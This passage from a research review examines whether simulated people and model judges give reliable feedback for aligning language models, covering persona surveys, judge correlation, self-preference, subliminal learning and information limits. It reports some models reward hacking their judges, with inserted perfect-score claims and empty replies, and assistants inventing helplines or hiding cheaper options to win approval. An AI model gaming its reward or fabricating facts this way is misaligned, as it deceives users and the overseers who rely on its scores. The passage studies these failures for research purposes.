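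Feedback based on a simulated outcome also can't penalize an omission that the outcome doesn't reveal. Liang and colleagues describe a failure in which a customer wants a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers have them, at \$950 and \$770, but the assistant mentions only the more expensive one. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and never learns about the other.

Delayed harms pose a similar problem. Liang and colleagues prove that, as $N$ grows, judgments made after $N$ simulated steps approach those based on the whole future. If each step counts 10 per cent less than the one before and the rewards at each step vary by at most 1, the error in comparing two assistants could still be 3.1 after ten steps, but falls to about 0.05 after 50. The proof does not show that the simulator's predictions are true. If a simulator wrongly predicts that a useless supplement cures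 colds, hindsight feedback will teach the assistant to recommend it, however little the assistant can influence the simulator.

The stakeholder scenes in MATRIX are less well protected against false claims because they start from the answer. If an answer invents a helpline, the user agent may call it and get help in the simulation.

### Engagement ratings in a simulated society

In SANDBOX, agents revise their answers partly to raise an engagement rating, and their peers, like El and Zou's customers, cannot check whether the text is true. If somebody asks for help with money, an answer that names a local hardship fund is more useful and more engaging than one that doesn't. If the fund doesn't exist, a peer may not know. The revised answer then goes into the training data, and LLaMA learns to supply similar made-up names.

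The effect may be weaker for LLaMA than in these experiments, for two reasons. First, peers also rate alignment, and their instructions include honesty, which works somewhat like Wei and colleagues' penalty. This may not be enough, because that penalty reduced coercion more than it reduced distortion of the facts. Second, the most serious misconduct came from models that kept generating new messages and learning from the reactions. LLaMA trains on a fixed record of other models' answers, so it can't learn by trial and error what fools a peer. El and Zou's models also trained on one fixed batch, and their increases in harm were mostly small.

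The model trained in Stable Alignment did well on both engagement and TruthfulQA, so it did not obviously become less truthful in order to be more appealing. But TruthfulQA tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a model could avoid all of them and still make up other things, such as a hardship fund that doesn't exist.

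## Studies that compare simulated judges with people

Suppose a language model plays a retired bus driver and says that a note about a barking dog is rude. That judgment may reflect what retired bus drivers think, or the model might say the same in any role. Simulated social feedback can reflect more than the model's own values only if the role changes its judgments. To be evidence about people, those changes must also match the differences between real people's judgments.

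Researchers can show the note to real bus drivers and compare their answers with the simulated ones. A match shows that the simulation is accurate on this question, but not why. If nearly everybody finds the note rude, a model that rates every blunt note as rude will match the bus drivers even if it has learned nothing about them.

Another approach is to keep the same model and change its persona, for instance to a nurse or a teenager. If the verdict never changes, the persona has no effect on it. Even if the verdict does change, the change may follow a stereotype.

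Researchers can also keep the persona and change the model. If two models playing the bus driver express opposite opinions, at least one of them is wrong about what most bus drivers think. If the models agree, they may both be right, or they may share a mistake because their training texts overlap a great deal.

### Typical answers with too little variety

Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, compared simulated survey answers with real ones. They built one persona from the profile of each of 14,000 European Social Survey participants, 500 from each of 28 countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini then played each persona and answered 15 attitude questions that the participant had also answered.

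| Measure | People | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the typical answer for the profile | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Correlation with the matched person's answer | – | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Variance explained by the profile (people's total variance = 1) | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Effective number of dimensions in the answers | 9.7 | 5.0 | 5.3 |

The models' answers were closer to the typical answer for a profile than real people's answers were. This helps if a developer wants to know what a group thinks on average.

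The low correlations with individuals are partly due to the limits of the profile, which explains only 19 per cent of the variance in people's answers. Even a perfect forecast from the profile would therefore correlate at only about √0.19 = 0.44 with what a person said. A model whose answers correlate at 0.59 with the typical answer should reach about 0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26, and Gemini reached 0.28.

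The lack of variety is more serious. The profile explains about 70 per cent of the variance in Gemini's answers and 73 per cent in GPT-5-mini's. Together with the figures in the table, this implies that among respondents with the same profile, Gemini's answers have about a third of the variance of people's, and GPT-5-mini's about a fifth. Repeated runs added only 12 per cent of the variance that the profile leaves unexplained in people.

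Ten simulated farmers with the same profile may agree on an answer that would divide ten real farmers. A simulated society is supposed to record how its members voted, whether six to four or ten to none, and this kind of persona can't reliably provide that information.

As a result, the models flatten social groups, exaggerating differences between profiles and shrinking differences within them. Personal values, such as attachment to tradition, account for more than half of the predictable part of Gemini's answers and about 70 per cent of GPT-5-mini's, compared with roughly a third for people. A simulated traditionalist is therefore more consistently traditional than a real one. Suchecki and Florès also cite Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), who found that models misrepresent and flatten identity groups.

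The gap remained when Suchecki and Florès allowed for random error in people's survey answers, which could make the answers look less predictable than the attitudes behind them. They tested two of the cheaper models from 2025, so stronger models may preserve more variety.

Simulated answers can still be useful when only the average matters. Suchecki and Florès describe a study by Maier and colleagues (2025) of 57 surveys about personal-care products, with 9,300 human responses. Language models wrote reactions in free text, which the researchers converted to ratings. The simulation reproduced people's ranking of the products about 90 per cent as reliably as people reproduce their own. El and Zou's simulated customers also predicted well how successful a trained model's sales pitches were overall.

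### Changing the persona or the model

A small change to a persona can make a simulation more accurate. In another study that Suchecki and Florès describe, adding a country label to the personas raised the median correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52, but accuracy about individuals stayed negligible.

How much a persona can contribute also depends on how much people with different backgrounds disagree. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Hu and Collier (2024), who found that persona variables usually explain less than 10 per cent of the variance in people's judgements about texts. On questions like these, a model's judgements as a bus driver would differ little from its judgements as a nurse, even if it played both perfectly.

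*Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026) varies both the persona of the simulated user and the model that plays it (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash). In one task, an assistant prepares a bedroom for users who care most about comfort or for users who want devices to run as briefly as possible. Several selected effects of the persona had the same direction with all three models, but in a task about stopping for breakfast the effect depended on the model. Some other parts of the set-up also differed, so the model may not be the only cause. Even where the effects were consistent across models, real users might react differently.

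The choice of model can also affect how a simulated society develops. In *The Silicon Society Cookbook*, Bück-Kaeffer, Sarangi and colleagues (2026) ran 595 simulations of a social network, varying seven settings such as the number of agents, the connections between them and the model that played them. The model had the largest influence, explaining about 27 per cent of the variance in how easily a classifier could recognise the posts as machine-written, but only 9 per cent in how far the agents' opinions converged. The opinion measures had no human baseline, so they can't show which model produced the most realistic society.

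Training a model to be a helpful assistant seems to make it worse at imitating people. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) compares seven models before and after instruction tuning, using five collections of conversations. If a model imitates people well, human text should be about as predictable to it as its own text. This was nearly true of the pretrained versions. After tuning, the models' own text was very predictable to them, and human text was much less so.

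This result is relevant to the choice of models in SANDBOX, where OpenAI's tuned models played all the agents. Pretrained models might have produced more realistic agents, but realistic agents can also be spiteful or prejudiced. A developer who wants a model to learn good conduct may prefer agents that are more decent than real people, though their reactions then reveal less about people. Kang and colleagues also tried a compromise in which a pretrained model writes several candidate replies and a tuned model picks one without rewriting it. This gave the best combination of accuracy and diversity in their experiments.

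### Reactions to real product and policy changes

In *Augur*, Khedar, Malhotra and Karn (2026) tested whether simulated reactions resemble the public's. Their system reads documents about a planned change, such as a new price or policy, and creates personas of the people the change would affect. The personas discuss it over several rounds, and the system then recommends one of five actions, such as going ahead or delaying.

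The researchers could find a record of the real public reaction for 16 past changes. Four judge models rated the simulated and real reactions without being told which was which. By their ratings, the simulations included between 67 and 90 per cent of the concerns that the public had raised, depending on the judge. This is encouraging for methods like MATRIX, whose main purpose is to find objections before the model answers.

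However, Khedar and colleagues didn't measure how many simulated concerns nobody had raised, so a simulation that listed every imaginable complaint would score perfectly. The simulations matched the overall direction of the public's reaction in 69 to 75 per cent of cases. Since 11 of the 16 changes had met with a backlash, always predicting a backlash would have been right 69 per cent of the time.

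Another test, on 50 past changes, measured whether the simulation improved the recommended action. Four models chose an action based on the decision's title alone, then based on the title and the simulation. The table shows how often their choice matched what had happened.

| Model | Title alone | Title and simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84 per cent | 80 per cent |
| GPT-5.2 | 46 per cent | 66 per cent |
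| Qwen3-32B | 52 per cent | 56 per cent |
| Gemma-3-27B | 48 per cent | 50 per cent |

The average gain was 5.5 percentage points. Khedar and colleagues had decided beforehand that the simulation would need to add at least 6, so they report a null result. Nearly all of the gain came from GPT-5.2, while the other three models improved by less than one point on average. GPT-5.2's improvement may not come from the simulated reactions. The system builds its simulation from the documents, so the transcript probably contains details of the change that the title leaves out. A fairer comparison would provide those details both with and without the simulation.

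Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84 per cent from titles alone, but it may already have known how some of the cases turned out, since they were real and on the public record. It had also helped the researchers label the outcomes. If the models that wrote the simulations knew the outcomes too, the simulations may have matched real concerns partly because the models remembered them. The results are therefore weak evidence of accuracy on unfamiliar cases, which would need to be tested with changes announced after the models' training ended.

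### Moral disagreement and minority views

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026), versions of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT matched the majority verdict of human annotators on moral questions 88 or 89 per cent of the time. The models and the annotators agreed much less on the moral principles they selected as the basis for their verdicts.

The study measures agreement by dividing the number of principles that both sides selected by the number that at least one side selected. If people choose promise-keeping and loyalty while a model chooses promise-keeping and harm, the overlap is one out of three, or 0.33. For principles of duty, the overlap between people and models was only 0.235. The leading models agreed with one another on reasons more than the people did.

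This matters for training on written feedback, because Stable Alignment teaches a model to reproduce judges' reasons as well as their ratings. A simulated neighbour could correctly reject an answer for reasons that few people would give, and the trained model would learn those reasons.

A high rate of agreement with the majority can also hide a judge's failure to represent minority views. Suppose 70 per cent of people accept an answer and 30 per cent object. A simulated judge that always accepts it agrees with the majority every time but never represents the objectors. A society of a hundred such judges would vote a hundred to none. PlurPO needs judges that represent minority views too, because its vetoes are meant to protect people whom a majority would overrule.

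*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) uses real dilemmas that people had judged. Models reproduced the range of opinion poorly when people strongly disagreed, and they relied on a narrower set of values than people did. Prompting the models to consider more values reduced the gap substantially. Some of the missing considerations are therefore available to the model, which fits Pang and colleagues' view that a simulation can draw out knowledge the model already has.

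Training on human choices also helps, but only partly. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) covers dilemmas about which patient should receive a kidney. After fine-tuning on a small number of human decisions, models agreed with people more and expressed indecision more often, but they still didn't reliably express it in the cases where people did.

### Shared errors and self-preference

If several model judges make the same mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten openly available models judged 1,133 pairs of answers, and their errors overlapped so much that together they provided only about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 across different models. SANDBOX's hundred agents are even more alike,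 because all the agents in a society run on the same model.

Using a mixture of models doesn't remove the problem. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), all 32 judges gave the wrong answer on 38 items of one language test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one. Some of the overlap may come from items that are difficult for any judge, so the models don't necessarily share the same bias. Either way, a developer who counts the judges' votes will get the wrong answer on those items.

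Models may also be biased towards their own writing. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than the other judges did. Hiding which model had written each answer removed only about 8 per cent of the bias, so most of it probably came from features of the text rather than the model's name.

The evidence on related models is less consistent. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma preferred the outputs of smaller models from its own family 3.80 percentage points more often than other judges did, and LLaMA did so 2.63 points more often, but Qwen did so 2.78 points less often. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same provider, because they marked wrong answers as right when they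 had made the same mistakes.

Self-preference could matter in MATRIX and PlurPO, where copies of one model write and judge the answers, and in SANDBOX, where gpt-3.5-turbo rated answers by other OpenAI models. Such judges may reward an answer partly because its style is familiar, and training would then push the model further towards that style. PlurPO worked about as well when some other models were used as simulators, so self-preference probably doesn't explain most of its results.

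### Traits that pass through generated data

A teacher model can also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading the training data, which Cloud and colleagues (2025) call subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure. Researchers prompt a teacher model to favour cats, for example, have it continue sequences of numbers, and then fine-tune another model on those numbers. The second model may come to favour cats too, although the data contains no mention of them.

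The effect appears most consistently when both models start from the same model. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the second model can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, so a test for only the original trait may miss some of the effect. It is unclear how general the effect is. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged.

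Subliminal learning is less likely in Stable Alignment, because OpenAI models generated the data and LLaMA was trained on it. In MATRIX, the same model plays the characters and is trained on the results. The MATRIX prompts give the characters personalities, much as Cloud and colleagues gave their teacher a love of cats, and the training data includes the characters' dialogue. Some traits of a simulated robber could conceivably reach the trained model even if the developers removed everything objectionable he said. The experiments with numbers don't show that this happens with simulated scenes, but researchers could test for it by changing the characters' irrelevant preferences and checking whether those preferences appear in the trained model.

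### Simulators trained on human data

Developers can make a simulated person more realistic by training the simulator on what people have written. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether this leads to a better assistant. They trained copies of one 3-billion-parameter assistant in conversations with different simulated users. Some of these users were a 14-billion-parameter model prompted to play a role. Others were the same model, first fine-tuned on users' messages from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Everything else stayed the same, including the judge models that supplied the rewards.

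In a study with 283 people, the assistant trained with the role-playing user won 50.6 per cent of comparisons with the original assistant, effectively no improvement. The assistant trained with the human-fitted user won 58.1 per cent against the original and 57.3 per cent against the one trained with the role-playing user. The margins of error were about 4 points. The role-playing user was apparently too predictable and cooperative to prepare an assistant for real people.

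Persona descriptions helped but didn't close the gap. On a benchmark judged by other models, an assistant trained with prompted personas beat the original in 61.3 per cent of comparisons, while one trained with the human-fitted user won 68.4 per cent. The benchmark also comes from WildChat, which may favour the assistant trained with the human-fitted user. In all these experiments the fitted model supplied only the user's side of the conversation, so the results show that realistic behaviour helps in training, but not whether a human-fitted judge would give better ratings.

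*HUMANLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that models fine-tuned to reproduce users' responses picked up their tone but often took the opposite stance. The paper's method trains an 8-billion-parameter model to infer a person's stance, emotions and values before writing the response. A judge model rewards it when its inferences match what the person wrote.

Wu and colleagues asked 111 people to describe their values and style, respond to a Reddit post, and then compare their response with three simulated ones. Participants judged HumanLM's the most similar 41.4 per cent of the time, compared with 30.6 per cent for the untrained model and 27.9 per cent for a model trained with a simpler reward. HumanLM's average similarity score was 6.5 out of 10. The paper gives two different figures, 55.9 and 68.6 per cent, for the share of people who found HumanLM's response at least mostly similar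 to their own, so its absolute accuracy is less clear than its lead over the other models.

*ODYSSIM* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used far more data, with 21.4 million interactions from 62 public datasets. Its 8-billion-parameter simulator averaged 64.6 on 23 tests of human simulation, about level with GPT-5.5 at 65.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 at 65.5. It did especially well as a simulated customer. In 165 customer-service tasks outside its training data, its reactions to the assistant scored 93.2 for similarity to people's, compared with 93.5 for real users.

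However, the simulator did less well on people's opinions about personal disputes, which are closer to what a simulated neighbour has to judge, scoring 42.0 to Claude Opus 4.7's 46.2. Zhou and colleagues also found that training against judge models led to reward hacking. In some social conversations, the model inserted claims that the relationship deserved a perfect score. In other tasks, it gave empty replies such as "I'm fine", because the judge deducted points for mistakes and short replies contained fewer. Changing the rewards largely fixed both problems. Zhou and colleagues warn that a better simulation of average behaviour may not be a better simulation of any particular population.

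*MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) uses a user simulator as a training environment for other models. The paper shows that ordinary assistant models are poor substitutes for real users. A GPT-5.5 agent completed 63.6 per cent of a set of customer-service tasks with real users, but 82.4 to 84.4 per cent when leading models played the users. With simulators trained to play users, the agent's completion rate was within 10.3 points of its rate with real users.

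Phan and colleagues trained their simulator on human conversations and on users' reports of why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They also rewarded it for 13 realistic habits, such as changing requirements halfway through or failing to answer a clarifying question. Agents trained with this 9-billion-parameter simulator averaged 29.5 on eight sets of tasks, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The improvement held with nine other simulated users, but no people took part in this test, so it is weaker evidence than Suh and colleagues' study. The benchmark scores also need some caution, because Phan and colleagues measured Zhou and colleagues' simulator at 58.8 on the index where its developers had reported 64.6. That 5.8-point difference is much larger than MIMESIS's lead of 0.8 points over Claude Opus 5.

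Fitting a simulator to human data partly corrects the excessive politeness, predictability and cooperation of role-playing assistants, and it can bring a persona's stance closer to a real person's. It also makes the method depend on data from people again. Developers can reuse a fitted simulator on new requests, whereas a human rating applies only to the answers people rated. But the simulator has the same gaps as its data. Zhou and colleagues' data over-represents English-language websites and Western cultures, so a developer who wanted reactions from a community rarely represented there would probably have to ask its members.

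## Mathematical arguments about what a model can learn from its own judgements

When one model plays everyone in a simulated society, no new information about real people enters after the simulation starts, and a theorem limits what a model can learn from training on the record. This limit is easy to overstate, because a model can behave much better without learning anything new about people.

### Processing cannot add information about people

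The theorem is the data-processing inequality, which Tran and Kiela also used when they compared single models with groups. Take a fact about people that could go either way, such as whether the residents of a certain village find a note through the door ruder than a knock, and call it $V$. Let $S$ be everything that goes into the simulation, including the model's weights, the prompts and the users' requests, and let $W$ be the model after training. If nobody consults the villagers along the way, then

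$$I(V;W)\le I(V;S)$$

where $I$ measures how much one thing reveals about another. However long the agents talk, the trained model can't reveal more about the villagers than the inputs did.

Suppose the two answers start out equally likely, and the model's pretraining text included one report from the village, of a kind that is right 90 per cent of the time. The report carries about 0.53 bits of information, where one bit would settle the question. If the agents pass the report on perfectly, their shared opinion is still right 90 per cent of the time. If an agent reverses it one time in ten, the next agent's version is right 82 per cent of the time and carries 0.32 bits. A hundred agents repeating the report to one another could become nearly certain without becoming any more accurate.

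The inequality holds on average, so a random turn in the conversation may still lead a mistaken model to the right answer. But the model can't distinguish that turn from an unlucky one, and over many villages it can't do better than the best guess its inputs allow.

How tight the limit is depends on what counts as an input. In SANDBOX, $S$ includes GPT-4 and the other OpenAI models, so LLaMA can learn a great deal about people as long as one of those models already contained the information. The three criteria in the rating prompt are also an input. PlurPO's developers tuned its prompts and settings against human endorsement rates, which may have added some information that the model lacked. The limit is tightest for MATRIX, where one model plays every role and people contribute only the prompts and the requests. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction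 Estimators* (2026) similarly argues that more computation can improve access to what the inputs contain, but only something like observation or independent verification adds new evidence.

*An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) describes a judge that learned repeatedly from its own previous outputs. The answers it assessed stayed the same, but it accepted fewer of them each time and eventually rejected nearly everything. The paper presents this as the decline the inequality predicts, but that claim seems too strong. The inequality implies only that such a judge can't systematically gain information about good answers, so a judge that drifted towards accepting everything would be equally consistent with it.

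Data can also contain information that is hard to use. The number 3,233 determines its two prime factors, 53 and 61, yet most people would need a while to find them. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) gives the example of BERT, an early language model. BERT's representation of a sentence contains no information that the sentence lacked, but it is much more useful as input to other programs. The paper defines a measure of information for a learner with limited knowledge, and the data-processing inequality doesn't hold for that measure.

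So the inequality limits a model's conduct only if the model already uses everything it knows. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024), which applies the inequality to models that align themselves, acknowledges that this is a strong assumption. The assumption is clearly false for MATRIX's base model, which could describe harms that its first answers did not account for.

### Selecting from answers the model can already write

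Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that a model can't create information by training on its own output. They argue that it can still improve by making hidden knowledge easier to reach, which they call sharpening. The model scores its own answers, and training shifts probability towards the high-scoring ones. The score can be the probability the model gives to the whole answer, or the model's verdict when prompted to act as a judge.

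A model can fail to produce a good answer even when it gives that answer the highest probability. Suppose it begins a note about a barking dog with "Your" 60 per cent of the time and with "Hello" 40 per cent of the time. After "Your", it divides its probability evenly among three complaints, so each has an overall probability of 20 per cent. After "Hello", it writes the same friendly request 90 per cent of the time, so that request has an overall probability of 36 per cent. A program that always picks the likeliest next word will start with "Your" and produce a complaint, although the friendly request is the likeliest note. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but finding the likeliest answer can be extremely hard in general.

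Huang and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 answers to each question, keeping the most likely one and fine-tuning the model on the selected answers. The accuracy of Phi3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by about 19 per cent on one set of mathematics problems and by about 2 per cent on an easier set, compared with picking the most likely word at each step. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best point during training. In some other tests, which selected answers without training, taking more samples made the results worse, either because the model was too weak to score its answers well or because short answers got higher scores.

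The probability a model assigns to an answer would often be a poor measure, on its own, of how well the answer follows norms. An uncensored model's most likely answer to a question about burning a car may well be a list of methods. MATRIX and PlurPO instead prompt the model to consider other people before it judges, and their success suggests that this elicits a better standard than the one the model follows by default.

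PlurPO closely fits the idea of sharpening, since a frozen copy of the model selects which of the model's candidate answers training should favour. MATRIX revises an answer instead of choosing among several, but its improvement could also come from sharpening.

Selection works only if the model sometimes writes the answer it should select. If a good answer has a probability of 5 per cent, 50 samples include it at least once 92 per cent of the time. If the probability is one in 10,000, they include it only 0.5 per cent of the time. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient,

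$$C=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(y^*\mid x)}\right]$$

where $\pi(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the untrained model gives to the highest-scoring answer $y^*$ to request $x$. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to $C$. A method that deliberately explores unusual answers can escape this requirement under further assumptions about the model.

Coverage may help explain PlurPO's large lead over the version trained on inferred human preferences. That version had a narrower pool of candidate answers, and even a good judge helps little when the candidates are poor.

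### When checking is easier than writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model can gain from judging its own answers. Their generation–verification gap is the average quality of the answers after the judge has filtered or reweighted them, minus the average quality before. Suppose 40 per cent of a model's answers are good, and its judge approves 80 per cent of the good answers and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The share of approved answers that are good is then

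$$\frac{0.4\times0.8}{0.4\times0.8+0.6\times0.3}=0.64$$

The gap is 24 percentage points, and a model that learned to write like the approved answers would improve by about that much. The model would not improve if the judge approved good and bad answers equally often, and it would get worse if the judge favoured flattering bad answers, however confident the judgements were.

On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8 per cent before filtering and 25.8 per cent after it. The smaller Qwen-2 models gained essentially nothing. Llama-2 7B also failed to improve on mathematics with nearly every way of judging. This may not cast doubt on the success of similarly small models in MATRIX, because noticing that a robbery hurts people is probably easier than checking a calculation.

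Song and colleagues also had one model write and a different one judge. The gap grew with a stronger judge and shrank with a stronger writer, whose mistakes were harder to find. Stable Alignment's results look similar, since the weakest base models gained the most.

On trivia questions, the gap was below one percentage point for all the Qwen-2 models. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, however, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found that models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. They fine-tuned eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and then asked the models either to state each fact or to judge a proposed answer.

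Tests of GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers showed a similar pattern. When the training data covered a fact too little, the models could neither state nor recognise it. With somewhat more coverage they could only recognise it, and with plenty they could do both. These results are compatible with Song and colleagues' if the right answer has to come from outside the model. A model may recognise a cure that a user names but never name it in its own answers, which leaves it no correct answer to select.

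The village illustrates all three cases. If the training text doesn't mention a village custom, a simulated villager can only guess. If the text mentions it a few times, the model may overlook the custom when drafting an answer but may notice the problem when prompted to react as a villager. Simulation can help most in this case. If the text discusses the custom at length, the model probably gets it right the first time.

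Davidson and colleagues distinguish facts from computation, where a checker can test an answer, and from aesthetic judgements, which are hard to measure objectively. How villagers usually react is a fact, but whether a note has the right tone is closer to an aesthetic judgement. A model may well prefer tactful notes to those it usually writes, but its preference is evidence of tact only if it matches people's preferences.

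The same experiments suggest a problem with norms that change. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an old fact with a new one in the training data, the models generated the new fact but judged both to be correct. A model trained on years of advice might similarly give current advice when asked, but still judge outdated advice to be correct.

The benefit of selection also runs out. In Song and colleagues' experiments, the gap fell almost to zero after two or three rounds of self-training. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) followed a 4-billion-parameter model through 15 rounds of writing its own mathematics questions and answers. They fitted a small model to each round's text and measured how much harder the next round's text was to predict. This measure of novelty reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked. It is useful as a warning,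 but it doesn't distinguish knowledge from gibberish, which would also be hard to predict.

### Learners who learn from one another

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses chains in which each learner learns only from the one before, which is relevant to models that keep learning from other models. Each learner has a prior, the probability it gives each option before seeing any evidence. It updates the prior by Bayes' rule, adopts an option and produces evidence for the next learner. The paper is about languages, but the mathematics applies equally to norms.

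Say norm A is to knock on the neighbour's door and norm B is to leave a note. Every learner starts with a prior of 0.7 for A and sees the previous learner deal with one noisy dog. Learners follow their own norm 90 per cent of the time, so the observation is right 90 per cent of the time. After seeing a knock, a learner gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.1}\approx0.95$$

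After seeing a note, it gives A a probability of 0.21.

Suppose each learner samples from this updated distribution, called the posterior. A learner who has seen a note then adopts A 21 per cent of the time. The table gives the chance that a learner further down the chain holds A.

| Learners after the first | First learner holds A | First learner holds B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 per cent | 28 per cent |
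| 2 | 81 per cent | 45 per cent |
| 3 | 76 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 5 | 72 per cent | 65 per cent |
| 10 | 70 per cent | 70 per cent |

Both chains converge to the prior. A learner who follows an A-holder switches to B about 12 per cent of the time, and one who follows a B-holder switches to A about 28 per cent of the time. When 70 per cent hold A, the switches in each direction balance, at about 8 per cent of all learners each. The first learner's norm has less and less influence down the chain, whereas the prior affects every learner afresh. Griffiths and Kalish prove that chains converge to the prior for any options and any amount of evidence, provided that the chain can get from any option to any other.

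The result is different if learners always pick the likelier norm. With observations that are right 90 per cent of the time, a learner who sees a note gives B a probability of 79 per cent and adopts it. Everyone simply copies what they saw, and the chain ends with A and B equally common, despite the prior. If observations are right only 65 per cent of the time, a learner who sees a note still gives A a probability of

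$$\frac{0.7\times0.35}{0.7\times0.35+0.3\times0.65}\approx0.56$$

and adopts A. From the second learner onwards, all of them hold A, whatever the first one held. A prior that gave B a 30 per cent chance has eliminated it in one step, because the evidence was too weak to outweigh a moderate preference.

The proofs assume that all learners have the same prior, learn in the same way and know how reliable the evidence is. Language-model training meets these assumptions only roughly. The shared prior is a reasonable approximation if developers start each round from the same base model, but the prior changes if they continue from the previous round's weights. Fine-tuning isn't exact Bayesian updating either. A model that generates varied answers behaves a little like a sampler, but keeping only the top-rated answer pushes it towards always picking the likelier option.

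The amount of evidence also affects how quickly learners drift toward the prior. In the example, the distance from the prior shrinks by about 40 per cent at each step when each learner sees one observation, but takes about 20 steps to halve when each sees five. A developer who trains on thousands of consistent examples could therefore run many rounds before the prior dominated, unless the examples contained little information about the norm in question.

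SANDBOX and MATRIX don't form long chains. In the original experiments, LLaMA learned once from OpenAI models with different priors, and MATRIX's model learned once from its own scenes. The closest thing to a chain is SANDBOX's memory, through which an agent's old answers shape its new ones.

Learners in a society may also have several teachers. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) revisits Griffiths and Kalish's result for populations. In a variation on the example, each sampling learner sees two random members of a large population and assumes that both follow the same norm. The population then settles at about 84 per cent for A instead of 70. Here the society's result does differ from its members' prior, but it only exaggerates their existing preference.

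One human observation per learner can be enough to overturn the prior's bias towards A, because each learner receives a new one. If each learner in the single chain of samplers also sees one real villager, and the villagers' norm is B and they follow it 90 per cent of the time, the share of learners who hold A falls from 70 to about 32 per cent.

### Counting the votes of many personas

A developer could hope that individual judges' mistakes cancel out in a vote. Under the right conditions they do, as the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. If eleven judges are each right 60 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that at least six are right is

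$$\sum_{k=6}^{11}\binom{11}{k}\,0.6^k\,0.4^{11-k}\approx0.75$$

If the judges all make the same errors, the majority is right 60 per cent of the time, the same as a single judge. If independent judges are each right only 40 per cent of the time, voting lowers accuracy to about 25 per cent.

Taking a majority vote among personas played by one model may not improve accuracy, even if the personas sometimes disagree. Suppose the model understands the norm behind 60 per cent of requests and misunderstands the rest. Each persona is right 90 per cent of the time on the first kind and 15 per cent on the second, or 60 per cent overall. A majority of eleven personas is almost always right on the first kind and almost always wrong on the second, so it is also right about 60 per cent of the time. Occasional disagreement makes the personas look independent, but the vote depends almost entirely on whether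 the model understood the norm.

Voting does help with random slips. If a persona has a 60 per cent chance of being right on every request, the majority answer from eleven separate attempts will be right 75 per cent of the time. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that, on three test datasets, the majority of a model's own answers was right more often than a single answer. If a model makes such slips, a developer could train it on its majority answers to make it more consistent.

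Using different models helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge whether one sentence followed from another, and counted the majority view of 100 human annotators as correct. Kohli estimates the number of independent votes as

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\phi$ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is about 2.2 votes. The majority was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 for the best single judge and about 94 if the errors had been independent. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

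As $k$ grows, the formula approaches a ceiling of $1/\phi$. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* derives the same kind of limit on the independent evidence that any number of judges can provide when all their errors are equally and positively correlated. At the correlation Kohli measured, a hundred judges would count for fewer than three independent ones, and a hundred agents run on one model would probably count for no more.

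Low correlation between personas' errors is useful only when it comes from differences in their knowledge. A persona that answered at random would make errors unrelated to the others', but its answers would carry no information. One model can produce personas with different knowledge only if it accurately represents how the groups differ.

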